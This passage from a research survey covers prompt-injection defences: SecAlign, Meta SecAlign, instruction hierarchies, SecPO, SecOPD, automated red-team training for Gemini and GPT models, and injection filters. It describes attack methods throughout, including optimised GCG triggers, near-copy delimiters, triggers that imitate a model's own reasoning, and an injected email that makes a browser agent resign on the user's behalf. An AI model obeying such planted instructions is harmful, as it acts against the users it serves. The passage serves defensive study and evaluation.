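SecAlign can make a model much worse at ordinary tasks, which the first tests did not show. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks the model completed fell from 59.8 to 6.2 per cent. One cause was that SecAlign always put the stray instruction at the end of the data during training, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction. In an agent with a long system message, the last instruction is often the user's request, and the model answered it with an empty message.

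Meta SecAlign puts the stray instruction at the beginning of the data in about half of the examples. It also uses the original model to write both the wanted and the unwanted responses, so that training doesn't pull it towards the style of an older model. Changing the position alone raised AgentDojo completion from 15.5 to 84.5 per cent. That is higher than the rate for the undefended model, which often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated calls in a loop. Chen and colleagues found no such gain on other models.

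Every static attack tested on the 70-billion-weight version succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. The optimised attack GCG still succeeded 47.1 per cent of the time on that version, and 20.7 per cent on the 8-billion-weight version. The paper states that prompt injection is not solved. Nasr and colleagues' later result is consistent with this, as their search attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time on the larger model.

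OpenAI's instruction hierarchy applies a similar idea to more than two kinds of text. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compares a language model to an operating system that runs every program, even a stranger's, with full privileges. It proposes ranking the sources of instructions, from the developer down to the output of tools, and training the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict. OpenAI created artificial conflicts between these levels and trained GPT-3.5 on them, first on examples of good responses and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback. It later used the method in GPT-4o mini. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and adjusts the DPO objective so that a violation near the top counts for more than one near the bottom.

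### What better searches found

Pandya and colleagues attacked the SecAlign versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, which they obtained from SecAlign's developers. They used 40 of the original 208 test cases and kept the goal of making the model print a particular word. They ran GCG and a method of their own that also uses the model's attention values, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others. The token budget in the table is the number of tokens the attacker may add around the injected sentence.

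| Token budget | Llama 3, GCG | Llama 3, new method | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

Success rates rose with the token budget in every column. The jump between 20 and 25 tokens probably overstates the effect of length, because the larger budgets also let the attacker put tokens on both sides of the injected sentence. With 40 cases, each success adds 2.5 percentage points, so the rise from 57.5 to 60 per cent reflects one more success. Even so, adding 15 tokens to a web page is trivial, and it raised the new method's successes on Llama 3 from 8 to 29.

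The GCG figures in the first row show that the original GCG search missed triggers that existed. In the *SecAlign* paper, Chen and colleagues reported that GCG succeeded 0 per cent of the time on the Llama 3 model and 1 per cent on the Mistral one. With the same budget, the same basic method now succeeded 12.5 and 32.5 per cent of the time. The choice of test cases can't explain the increase, since 1 per cent of 208 cases is about two, and Pandya and colleagues counted 13 successes on Mistral.

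GCG is easy to run badly. Pandya and colleagues found that it worked almost as well on average when it ignored the gradient, which Hofer and colleagues also found on AgentDojo. Pandya and colleagues also found that the random starting point could decide whether a run succeeded, so a single run from a fixed start may fail on a model that another run would break. They recommend testing a defence with several starting points and a range of token budgets, and judging it by how slowly the attack's success rate rises as the budget grows.

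StruQ did worse. GCG alone broke 28 of the 40 cases on Mistral and 23 of the 40 on Llama 3. The new method then broke 10 of the remaining 12 on Mistral and 8 of the remaining 17 on Llama 3, bringing the totals to 95 and 77.5 per cent.

These results assume a white-box attacker who also knows the rest of the model's input, including the user's request. Pandya and colleagues call this knowledge of the input "often unrealistic", and the attacker in the café example would not normally know what else was in the inbox. StruQ and SecAlign were originally tested under the same assumptions, so the new figures are a fair test of the original claims, but they are a poor estimate of what a stranger could do to a commercial assistant. The attacks also only had to make the model produce one fixed word, and an attack that has to copy private information into the output would be harder to optimise.

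Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, questioned the use of that fixed word because the original success rates came mainly from one injected sentence, and a model might resist that sentence but not others. They built 4,900 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task from seven kinds of language task, such as spam detection and summarising, and another 1,000 from multiple-choice exam questions. Their score measures how well the model completes the attacker's task, from 0 to 1. For tasks with a right answer, it equals the success rate.

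A hand-written attack that combined several known tricks scored 0.06 on the language tasks and 0.14 on the exam questions against SecAlign's Llama 3 model, and 0.03 and 0.10 against StruQ's. Against the undefended model, it scored 0.52 and 0.46. These results mostly support the claim of near-zero success on hand-written attacks. Some of the remaining successes on the exam questions may be chance, because a model that gets the user's question wrong can happen to give the attacker's answer.

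GCG, by contrast, scored 0.24 against SecAlign on a smaller sample of 50 cases and 0.72 on another of 25. Against StruQ, it scored at least 0.80 on both. SecAlign's resistance to optimised attacks therefore depended heavily on what the attacker wanted the model to do.

Jia and colleagues also disputed that the two defences left the models as useful as before. The developers had used a judge model to compare each model's responses with those of a much older model, which both the defended and the undefended versions beat most of the time. When Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with the undefended one, SecAlign's responses won 36 per cent of the time and StruQ's 22 per cent. Accuracy on the exam questions fell from 0.45 to about 0.35 with either defence.

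The instruction hierarchy did worst in their tests. The same hand-written attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 on GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues had measured 1 per cent on that model, using a simpler hand-written attack that tried to make it print a single word. Their test passed the data through a dummy tool so that the hierarchy would give it the lowest rank. This training does not teach a model to ignore instructions in text that an application places in the user's message, so a result is hard to interpret unless we know where the tester put the data. The attacks and tasks also differed, and any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

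### Why training leaves gaps

Fine-tuning changes the probability of each response but never reduces it to zero. In the invented example, SecAlign's objective made the dinosaur answer far less likely, but only for an input with that particular wording. The probabilities depend on every token in the input, including the attacker's. The output has to depend on the data, because a summary that ignored the email would be useless, so training can weaken some kinds of influence but can't rule them out.

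The reserved delimiters give only partial protection. The front end removes the exact tokens, but the model works with embeddings, and some ordinary tokens have embeddings close to the reserved ones. When Chen and colleagues tried near-copies of StruQ's delimiters by hand, at most 1 per cent of the attacks worked. Jia and colleagues combined near-copies with optimisation, and GCG's score against SecAlign on the language tasks rose from 0.24 to 0.46.

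Training examples also cover only a tiny fraction of possible injections. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{125}$ ways to fill 25 positions, while the dataset behind SecAlign and its successors supplies about 19,000 examples with data to inject into. A model has to generalise from those examples, and many different rules fit them equally well. SecAlign's examples perfectly fitted the wrong rule, "Ignore the last instruction". The security results also showed slight signs of this rule. On a broader benchmark, a hand-written attack succeeded against SecAlign's Llama 3 model 6.5 per cent of the time at the end of the data, where training had always placed injections, and 11 per cent of the time at the start.

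The models do learn something closer to the intended rule. Chen and colleagues asked Meta SecAlign to paraphrase sentences that were themselves commands, which requires treating a command as text to work on. It paraphrased 78.9 per cent of them correctly, compared with 19.8 per cent for the undefended model. A list of known attack phrases would not help with that task. But the model learned this rule from ordinary sentences, and an optimiser searches for unusual inputs where the rule fails.

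### Optimising attacks during training

Researchers on image classifiers met the same problem years earlier and responded with adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout its training. Chen and colleagues give the standard form, which is equivalent to

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta, x^{*}, y)\right], \qquad x^{*} = \arg\max_{v \in C(\hat{x})} \mathcal{L}(\theta, v, y)$$

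where $\hat{x}$ is a clean example, $C(\hat{x})$ is the set of attacked versions $v$ of it that the rules allow, and $y$ stands for the target responses. For the current weights $\theta$, the inner step, on the right, looks for $x^{*}$, the attacked version with the highest loss. The outer step, on the left, adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The weights have now changed, so the next round has to look for a new worst case. SecAlign replaces the inner step with a fixed recipe $\mathcal{A}$ that writes every injection before training starts:

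$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta, \mathcal{A}(\hat{x}), y)\right]$$

Once the model has learned to resist a fixed set of attacks, the loss approaches zero and the model has little left to learn from them, even if it has other weaknesses. With an inner search, training continues to look for weaknesses that remain as the model improves. But if the search is weak, training can end with a low loss on a model that a better attacker would break easily.

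Chen and colleagues knew about this option but rejected it because GCG took more than 30 minutes per example. One pass through 19,000 examples would take over 9,000 hours on a single processor. Large companies had the computing power to do more, and Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that its automated red team had found. Academic groups had to wait for attacks that needed less computation.

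*SecPO*, which Sizhe Chen and others released in October 2026, uses a language model to search for effective injections during training. For each training example, the attacking model makes up to 240 attempts against the current version of the defended model, and training uses the most successful. The whole run took 18 hours on 16 graphics processors for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Three adaptive attacks not used in training succeeded 10.5 per cent of the time on average against SecPO, compared with 89.6 per cent against Meta SecAlign.

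*SecPO* also changes the objective. DPO compares the model with its frozen copy on the injected input, where the frozen copy behaves badly, so it holds the model close to the behaviour that training is meant to remove. *SecPO* instead compares the model with what the frozen copy would do without the injection. In the earlier example, suppose the frozen copy gives the function a log-probability of −15 and the dinosaur answer −80 when the dinosaur question is absent. The model that had reached −18 and −60 had a DPO loss of about 0.006, with almost nothing left to learn. Under the new objective, its gains are −3 and 20, the value inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (-3 - 20) = -2.3$, and its loss is about 2.4. Training therefore keeps pushing the dinosaur answer down towards the level it would have without the question. With the same simple injections for both objectives, the average log-probability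 of unwanted responses fell to about −400 under DPO and −700 under the new objective.

The second model in *SecPO* complicates the case for searching for attacks during training. It is a version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, trained on a fixed set of injections saved from the Llama run, with no search against the model itself. On AgentDojo, the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded against it in 8.8 per cent of scenarios within 800 attempts, compared with 78.8 per cent for Meta SecAlign on the same base model and 81.3 per cent with no fine-tuning. Training on a fixed set of attacks can evidently make a model much more resistant if those attacks are strong.

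Strong attacks may not even be the most important ingredient. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, kept to simple injections and changed the feedback. DPO marks a whole response as wanted or unwanted, but a hijacked model often does the user's task properly and then adds what the attacker asked for. SecOPD lets the model write its own response to an injected input. The frozen copy, which sees the same input without the injection, then scores each token:

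$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z_t \mid x_{\text{clean}}, z_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

Here $z_t$ is the token at position $t$, $z_{<t}$ is the response before that token, and $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the input without the injection. Training makes a token more likely if its score is positive and less likely if its score is negative. Tokens that answer the user keep a high score, and tokens that appear only because of the injection get a low one.

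Both papers tested versions of Qwen3.6-27B against PISmith, the attacker trained by reinforcement learning. They trained a new attacker for each defended model and gave it ten tries at each goal.

| Method | Injections used in training | Feedback | PISmith success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 98% |
| Meta SecAlign | Simple, fixed | Whole response | 94.0% |
| SecOPD | Simple, fixed | Each token | 9.0% |
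| SecPO | Optimised on another model, fixed | Whole response, clean reference | 1.8% |

If the training attacks were the main problem, SecOPD should have failed like Meta SecAlign. It didn't, so a good part of Meta SecAlign's weakness must have come from how it learned from its examples. Token-level feedback is not the whole explanation for the newer methods' better results, because SecPO does without it. Both newer methods measure the model against its own behaviour on the clean input. This reading rests on one attack on one base model, and the two papers used slightly different rules for counting a success.

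Comparisons across these papers need care. When Meta SecAlign's recipe on this base model is tested with six static attack styles on the same benchmark, the attack success rate is 2.9 per cent in *SecPO*, 6.4 per cent in *Meta-SecAlign* and 28.9 per cent in *SecOPD*, although the three papers have authors in common. The spread must come from differences in training runs or judging, and it is larger than many of the improvements that papers in this field report.

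The new defences seem to reduce usefulness very little. SecOPD averaged 88.1 per cent on seven benchmarks, the same as the undefended model. But when Peng and colleagues examined 46 mathematics problems that only the undefended model had solved, they found that in 20 of them the SecOPD model had switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer. A rival method that used reinforcement learning with one score per response was less secure and less useful than SecOPD. PISmith succeeded against it 61.2 per cent of the time, and the defended model's average usefulness score fell to 83.1 per cent.

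The results for SecPO and SecOPD come from their own developers, as SecAlign's did before outsiders tested it. *SecPO* bases its main claims on attackers who can't read the weights, on the grounds that gradient-based triggers look like gibberish and a filter can catch them. That is reasonable for a commercial service, but it leaves largely open the white-box question that Pandya and colleagues raised. SecPO's AgentDojo tests also used a prompting defence that repeats the user's request, so the figures don't measure the effect of fine-tuning alone. Peng and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may break their model.

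Both methods rely on the application to mark which text is untrusted. Neither protects an agent that has to work this out itself, for example when a user pastes a stranger's email into the chat.

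## Training production models on attacks found by automated red teams

Companies that run commercial assistants can pay for the attack search that academic groups long did without. They use automated red teams, which are programs and models that attack the company's own assistant, and train the next version on the attacks that work. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 this way, and in May 2025 Shi and colleagues published the procedure with results from before and after the training.

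### Gemini 2.5

To build their training set, Shi and colleagues first generated varied conversations in which an assistant uses tools to carry out a user's request. They then ran automated attacks on these conversations to find triggers, and paired each attacked conversation with a corrected response, in which the model does the user's task and ignores the trigger. For the inbox described earlier, one example would contain the request for a summary, the three emails with a version of the café note found by the automated attack, and a summary that doesn't recommend the café. StruQ and SecAlign instead create injections from a fixed recipe, regardless of which ones the model tends to follow.

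Shi and colleagues left the calendar tools out of the training conversations so that they could use a calendar scenario to test whether the model's resistance carried over to tools it had not practised with. They then ran a static test, as well as adaptive attacks against Gemini 2.5 and its predecessor, Gemini 2.0.

| Test | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest adaptive attack, email scenario | 99.8% | 53.6% |
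| Strongest adaptive attack, calendar scenario (held out) | 100% | 94.6% |
| Adaptive attack using random tokens | 98.6% | 0% |
| Static set of 1,799 old attack prompts | 92% | 18% |

After training, adaptive attacks succeeded about 47 per cent less often on average, but results varied widely between scenarios. In the email scenario, training roughly halved the success rate of the strongest attack. In the calendar scenario, the strongest attack still succeeded about 19 times in 20. Developers keep connecting assistants to new tools, and the calendar result may better indicate what to expect when they do. It is only one scenario, though, and another unfamiliar tool might have given a different result.

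The random-token attack stopped working completely. Strings of random tokens don't look like normal writing, so the model could learn to ignore them based on appearance alone. A trigger in ordinary prose lacks that cue, so the model has to identify who the instruction came from. Gemini 2.5 also differs from Gemini 2.0 in ways other than this training, so some of the change in every row may have other causes.

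Success on the old prompts fell by four-fifths after training, but an attacker who adapted to the new model could still hijack it more than half the time in the email scenario and nearly always in the calendar one. The static result alone would therefore have badly overstated how much training had helped. It does show that text which worked on earlier models mostly stops working, which gives some protection against attackers who copy old triggers.

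Shi and colleagues tried several external defences. One of them, a warning added to the prompt, lowered the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 to 6.2 per cent. A warning takes almost no effort to add, so combining it with a trained model is attractive. It is less clear how well the combination would hold up against a stronger search for attacks, since Nasr and colleagues later defeated two other defences that add wording to the prompt. The 6.2 per cent figure probably depends as much on the attacks Google ran as on the model.

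### Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

Training on one batch of attacks doesn't address the weaknesses the red team missed, and a new model may have some of its own, so OpenAI repeats the process. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the cycle for the agent in Atlas, a browser in which a model can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf.

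The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. Before it commits to a trigger, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise the draft and test it again, several times over. Outsiders don't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI expects its own attacker to find weaknesses before they do. Kurakin and colleagues' tests on Gemini 4 Argon support the idea that seeing the agent's reasoning helps an attacker.

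In one attack the program found, an email in the user's inbox contains instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email while working on the reply, follows the instructions and resigns on the user's behalf.

OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. In December 2025, after the attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a retrained version. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model, and it can feed techniques used by real attackers into the same cycle. The automated attacker found strategies that were absent from OpenAI's human red-teaming campaign and from outside reports. OpenAI gives no success rates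 from before or after the retraining, so outsiders can't tell how much harder the new agent is to hijack.

In July 2026, OpenAI published figures for GPT-Red, the much larger attacker that it trained by self-play, in which attacker and defender models train at the same time. Wallace and colleagues start each round by giving the defender an ordinary task and the attacker a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside server. They also set a place where outside content enters the task, such as a tool's output. The attacker sees limited information about the task, tests drafts on the defender and submits one trigger. Automatic checks reject triggers that depend on changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender then carries on with its task with the trigger in place. The attacker earns a reward if the hijack succeeds, and the defender earns one if it resists the trigger and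 completes the user's task.

This is adversarial training as defined earlier, with GPT-Red doing the inner search for the worst case. It doesn't need corrected responses like those in Google's training set, because the developer only has to check the outcome of each round. That check has to include whether the model completed the user's task, because otherwise a model could earn its reward by abandoning any task that involved suspicious text.

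Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against many different defenders so that it would learn to probe for weaknesses instead of memorising the quirks of one model. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which proposes an attacker designed for variety, reports that GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections written by the finished GPT-Red. Weaker forerunners had supplied attacks for training earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to OpenAI's paper and GPT-5.3 according to its announcement. One forerunner had found triggers that imitate the target's written reasoning, so that the target treats planted instructions as its own earlier conclusions. That fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that writing style has more influence inside a model than role tags. According to OpenAI's announcement, these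 triggers succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capabilities and no increase in improper refusals.

Only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks in the test were new to GPT-Red, but GPT-Red had also supplied the attacks used to train GPT-5.6 Sol. The low rate therefore shows that the model has learned to resist GPT-Red, not that it would resist a capable attacker using different methods. The figure also covers only direct injection, while an email assistant mainly faces indirect injection. For indirect injection, OpenAI says that its latest model scores above 97 per cent on several tests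 of developer tools and browsing.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is poor at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited in its ability to produce injections in images. Training a model on GPT-Red's attacks is therefore unlikely to help much against either kind.

Google describes a similar continuous process for Workspace, its office software. It catalogues new attacks from internal and external programmes, including human red teams, so that it can defend against them before real attackers use the same methods. Damianakis and Psounis report that, for Gemini 4, Google rewards its red-teaming system for finding fundamentally different ways to manipulate the model, not for rewording old attacks.

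Training a model against injections that arrive by one route can make it more vulnerable to those that arrive by another, which is a reason to vary the attacks used in training. Damianakis and Psounis report an example from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document Anthropic published with the model's release. Training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes into the chat.

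### More attacks, but not more kinds of attack

The Anthropic case concerns where the hostile text arrives, but a training set can also contain too few kinds of attack, even when it is very large. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test of this by researchers from three universities: Waterloo in Canada, Zhejiang in China and KTH in Sweden. They ran PISmith and RL-Hammer, another attacker trained by reinforcement learning, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They kept every trigger that worked and used reinforcement learning to retrain one copy of the model on each attacker's triggers. They then tested both retrained models against three attacks that were in neither training set.

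| | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks the attacker broke | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst result against three new attacks | 47.5% (19 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |

PISmith broke about twice as many practice tasks as the other red team and collected far more attacks, yet the model trained on its attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on the smaller collection. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups that the researchers tried. The test used only 40 tasks, which were hard because the researchers had picked ones where simple attacks already worked on the unprotected model. The result shows that the larger collection was worse to train on than the smaller one, but because of how the tasks were picked, it doesn't show that training is worse than no training.

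The researchers attribute the difference at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a successful trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse it across tasks. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but the checks compare wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the tool passed its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of rewordings of a few tricks may learn to resist those tricks well but little else.

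This explains why a larger collection might fail to help, but it doesn't fully explain why PISmith's did worse. By the researchers' measure, both collections stopped gaining much variety early on. PISmith also collected fewer working attacks for each practice task it broke, about 19 compared with about 23 for RL-Hammer, so the raw counts don't suggest that its collection was more repetitive. The two collections came from different tools and could differ in many ways besides variety. A cleaner test would train one model on all of PISmith's attacks and another on a smaller, more varied selection of them.

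An earlier paper from the same three institutions, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, comes closer to isolating the effect. The researchers added attacks to a training set that clustered on two templates, and Damianakis and Psounis report that the ASR for a family of attacks outside the training set rose from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. Adding data thus made the model slightly less resistant to a kind of attack it had not been trained on. Two studies from the same institutions are not independent confirmation, but work on jailbreaks is consistent with this result. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which models resisted unseen jailbreaks better when the training set covered more skills but stayed the same size.

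Rewarding an automated attacker only for success encourages it to repeat the same techniques, and a high success rate can hide this. Damianakis and Psounis measured the trade-off between success rate and variety, using a catalogue of 34 injection techniques. They ran their own attacker on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B, with 529 attempts allowed per scenario. When the attacker kept refining a strong starting trigger, it succeeded in 67.0 per cent of scenarios, and its successful attacks covered 20 of the techniques. When it worked through the whole catalogue instead, it succeeded in only 42.9 per cent of scenarios but covered 31 techniques. A developer choosing an attacker by its success rate would pick the first approach and might get a worse training set.

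That last step is a conjecture, because Damianakis and Psounis did not train a model on either set of attacks. Their measure also favours their own method, since the same catalogue guides the attacker and defines coverage. They checked this by comparing the attacks' embeddings, which don't depend on the catalogue. At equal sample size, the average distance between attacks was 0.47 for their method and 0.45 for PIMiner, the most varied rival by this measure. A second embedding-based measure gave both the same score. Their method's advantage in variety is therefore much clearer when they count techniques than when they compare embeddings.

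A general search can also leave one technique underexplored for a long time. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which an adaptive attacker broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40 per cent of scenarios within 150 attempts. When the attacker could only use the technique of faking the structure of the conversation, it succeeded in 64 per cent of the same scenarios. Training data from the unrestricted attacker would probably have contained too few examples of the technique that worked best.

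Researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH have built two training methods to correct for this. The earlier one, RETA, gives the attacker a larger reward for a successful trigger whose strategy isn't explained by earlier triggers. It uses a running dictionary of strategies to measure how much of each trigger is new. The later one, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for using a technique it hasn't used before. Both methods also train the defended model to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it.

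None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10 per cent of the time against RETA, and the averages for the two models tested were 2.92 and 3.75 per cent. According to Zorz, attackers that revised their triggers over about 250 tries broke at most 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks on three models trained with PIPETTE. With no attack present, the retrained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86 per cent for the original. These are strong results for small models, but training on varied attacks may not explain all of the improvement. A model that checks each action against the user's request can reject an unfamiliar trigger, so this checking could account for much of the improvement.

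## Input and output filters, and why they miss optimised injections

RETA and PIPETTE train a model to check its own actions. A filter does the checking outside the model, so a company can use one with a commercial model whose weights it can't change. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a main reason for building DataFilter.

### What goes in and what comes out

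A perplexity filter takes in text and measures how badly a language model predicts it. For a text of $n$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. The filter blocks any text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. Gradient-based attacks often produce strings of unrelated tokens with very high perplexity, while the café note, in plain English, would have a perplexity similar to any other email's. Averaging over a long email can hide a short run of gibberish, so Shi and colleagues also tried averaging over short windows and blocking a text if any window was over the threshold. Code, web addresses and mathematics are hard to predict and can cause false alarms.

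A trained classifier estimates the probability that a text contains an attack, based on examples it has learned from. Meta's PromptGuard is one such classifier. The version that Wang and colleagues tested has 86 million weights, about a hundredth as many as a small chat model, so running it on every document takes little compute.

A developer can also ask a language model for a yes-or-no answer on whether there is a prompt injection. Shi and colleagues tested three versions of this, which differ mainly in what the checking model receives. In self-reflection, the assistant's own model checks the retrieved text, and sometimes its response, for a prompt injection. The other two versions use a separate model that receives the assistant's response. The "retrieved data classifier" also receives the untrusted data, while the "user instruction classifier" receives the user's request instead. If the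 user wanted a summary and the assistant is about to forward the inbox to a stranger, the user instruction classifier can flag the response even though its input doesn't include the stranger's email.

Other filters return altered text instead of a verdict. The simplest has another model paraphrase the data, in the hope that the trigger's exact wording matters and won't survive. PromptArmor has a large commercial model point out the injection and then deletes the matching text. DataFilter is a Llama model with 8 billion weights that takes in the user's instruction and the data, and returns the data without the injected part. Its training minimises

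$$-\log p_\theta(x_{\text{clean}} \mid u, x)$$

where $u$ is the user's instruction, $x$ the data as received and $x_{\text{clean}}$ the same data without the injection. Wang and colleagues made the examples by inserting instructions from one item of a public dataset into another, much as SecAlign does. A quarter of the examples contain no injection, so that the filter learns to leave clean data alone. Copying text with one part missing turned out to be surprisingly hard to learn. Early versions deleted the injection and then made up an ending for the document, so the training set also includes documents that stop abruptly. A rewriting filter has to finish before the main model can start, whereas a classifier can run alongside it.

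Finally, a fixed check is ordinary code that compares an output with a rule, such as a ban on any response containing a particular password. It uses no model and always gives the same result for the same output.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Any filter that produces a score needs a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. How serious these false positives are depends on how rare attacks are.

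As an illustration, suppose an assistant reads a million documents and 1 in 10,000 is malicious. The filter detects 90 per cent of malicious documents and has a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It then raises 90 true alarms on the 100 malicious documents and 9,999 false ones on the 999,900 harmless documents:

$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

Fewer than one in a hundred of the filter's alarms is real. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless documents, 99 per cent of its alarms would be real, so a good result on a balanced test can hide the problem. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent. False alarms are a bigger problem for agents, which read many documents. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, a task that involves 20 harmless documents would set off at least one false alarm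 18 per cent of the time, treating the documents as independent.

Some measured false-alarm rates are far above 1 per cent. Shi and colleagues ran their filters on spam emails that contained no injections. The retrieved data classifier wrongly flagged 31 per cent of cases with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82 per cent with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They think this happened because the checking model had been fine-tuned to spot harmful content in general, and spam resembles some of that content. Self-reflection wrongly flagged 2 per cent with Pro and none with Flash. In agent tests, false alarms can leave ordinary tasks unfinished. Wang and colleagues found that putting Data Sentinel in front of GPT-4o cut the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks completed from 81.4 to 36.6 per cent.

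### Eight defences around Gemini 2.0

Shi and colleagues tested eight external defences on Gemini 2.0, one at a time, in a single calendar scenario. The user asks for a summary of a meeting invitation, and the attacker wants the model to copy the user's passport number into the event's description. Shi and colleagues first attacked each defence with triggers optimised against the undefended model, then with new triggers optimised with that defence in place. They used three attack methods each time, and the table gives the highest success rate of the three. For a filter that returns a verdict, an attack counts as successful only if the filter misses it.

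| Defence | Kind | Triggers optimised without the defence | Triggers optimised against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections | Added to prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Added to prompt | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Warning after the data | Added to prompt | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewriting | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Perplexity | Threshold | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Second check by same model | 44.2% | 66.2% |
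| Retrieved data classifier | Separate model | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User instruction classifier | Separate model | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The adaptive attack equalled or beat the non-adaptive one in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and attack method. In the other eight, the non-adaptive triggers did better, sometimes by a wide margin. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences make the attacker's score too noisy to optimise without making the model any safer. A real attacker can try both sets of triggers, so the higher figure in each row is the fairer measure, though a better search might still beat it. For the retrieved data classifier, the higher figure is 68.2 per cent of attacks let through and the lower is 14.8 per cent.

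The perplexity filter did badly even against the attack it was made for. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the best random-token trigger from the undefended model still succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time. In earlier tests on Gemini 1.5, the same kind of filter had detected about 70 per cent of such triggers. The models and scenarios differed, and the 70 per cent is a share of all the triggers, while the 97.8 per cent is the success rate of the best one. A filter can detect most triggers and still fail, because an attacker needs only one that it misses.

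If a checker relies on a written question, its results can also vary with the wording. In the Gemini 1.5 tests, self-reflection detected between 22.8 and 81.6 per cent of attacks, depending on which of three descriptions of prompt injection the model received.

The user instruction classifier was the clear exception, apparently because its input never includes the attacker's text, which makes it hard for an attacker to influence. But this scenario also suited it, because a user who asks for a summary of an invitation has given no reason to edit the event. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the classifier blocks legitimate actions that look unrelated to the request.

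### Instructions that are wrong only in context

Suppose the user asks the assistant to forward work emails to a work account, and an injected instruction changes the address. The assistant's next action is still to forward an email, as the user wanted, so Shi and colleagues say the user instruction classifier may miss the injection.

Input filters have the opposite difficulty, since they can detect a suspicious sentence but may not be able to tell whether it belongs there. One of AgentDojo's emails is a to-do list for the week, full of commands that belong there. When Wang and colleagues trained an early filter without the user's instruction, it stopped every AgentDojo attack by deleting anything that resembled an instruction, including much that the tasks needed. The final version, DataFilter, also takes the user's instruction as input, so it can keep the relevant commands. An attacker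 can therefore try to make an injection look relevant. Some of the triggers that later got past DataFilter were presented as a necessary step in the user's task, a disguise that had also worked against prompting defences.

Small classifiers can also fail because they learn the usual wording of attacks. InjecAgent, a set of simulated tool outputs containing injections, has a plain version and one that adds a stock phrase telling the model to disregard earlier instructions. In Wang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, PromptGuard cut the success rate of the version with the phrase from 38.6 to 0.1 per cent. It made almost no difference to the plain version, which succeeded 33.8 per cent of the time with PromptGuard and 34.4 per cent without it. The injected tasks were the same in both versions, so PromptGuard was evidently reacting to the phrase, which an attacker can leave out with little loss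 of success.

### The filter as a target

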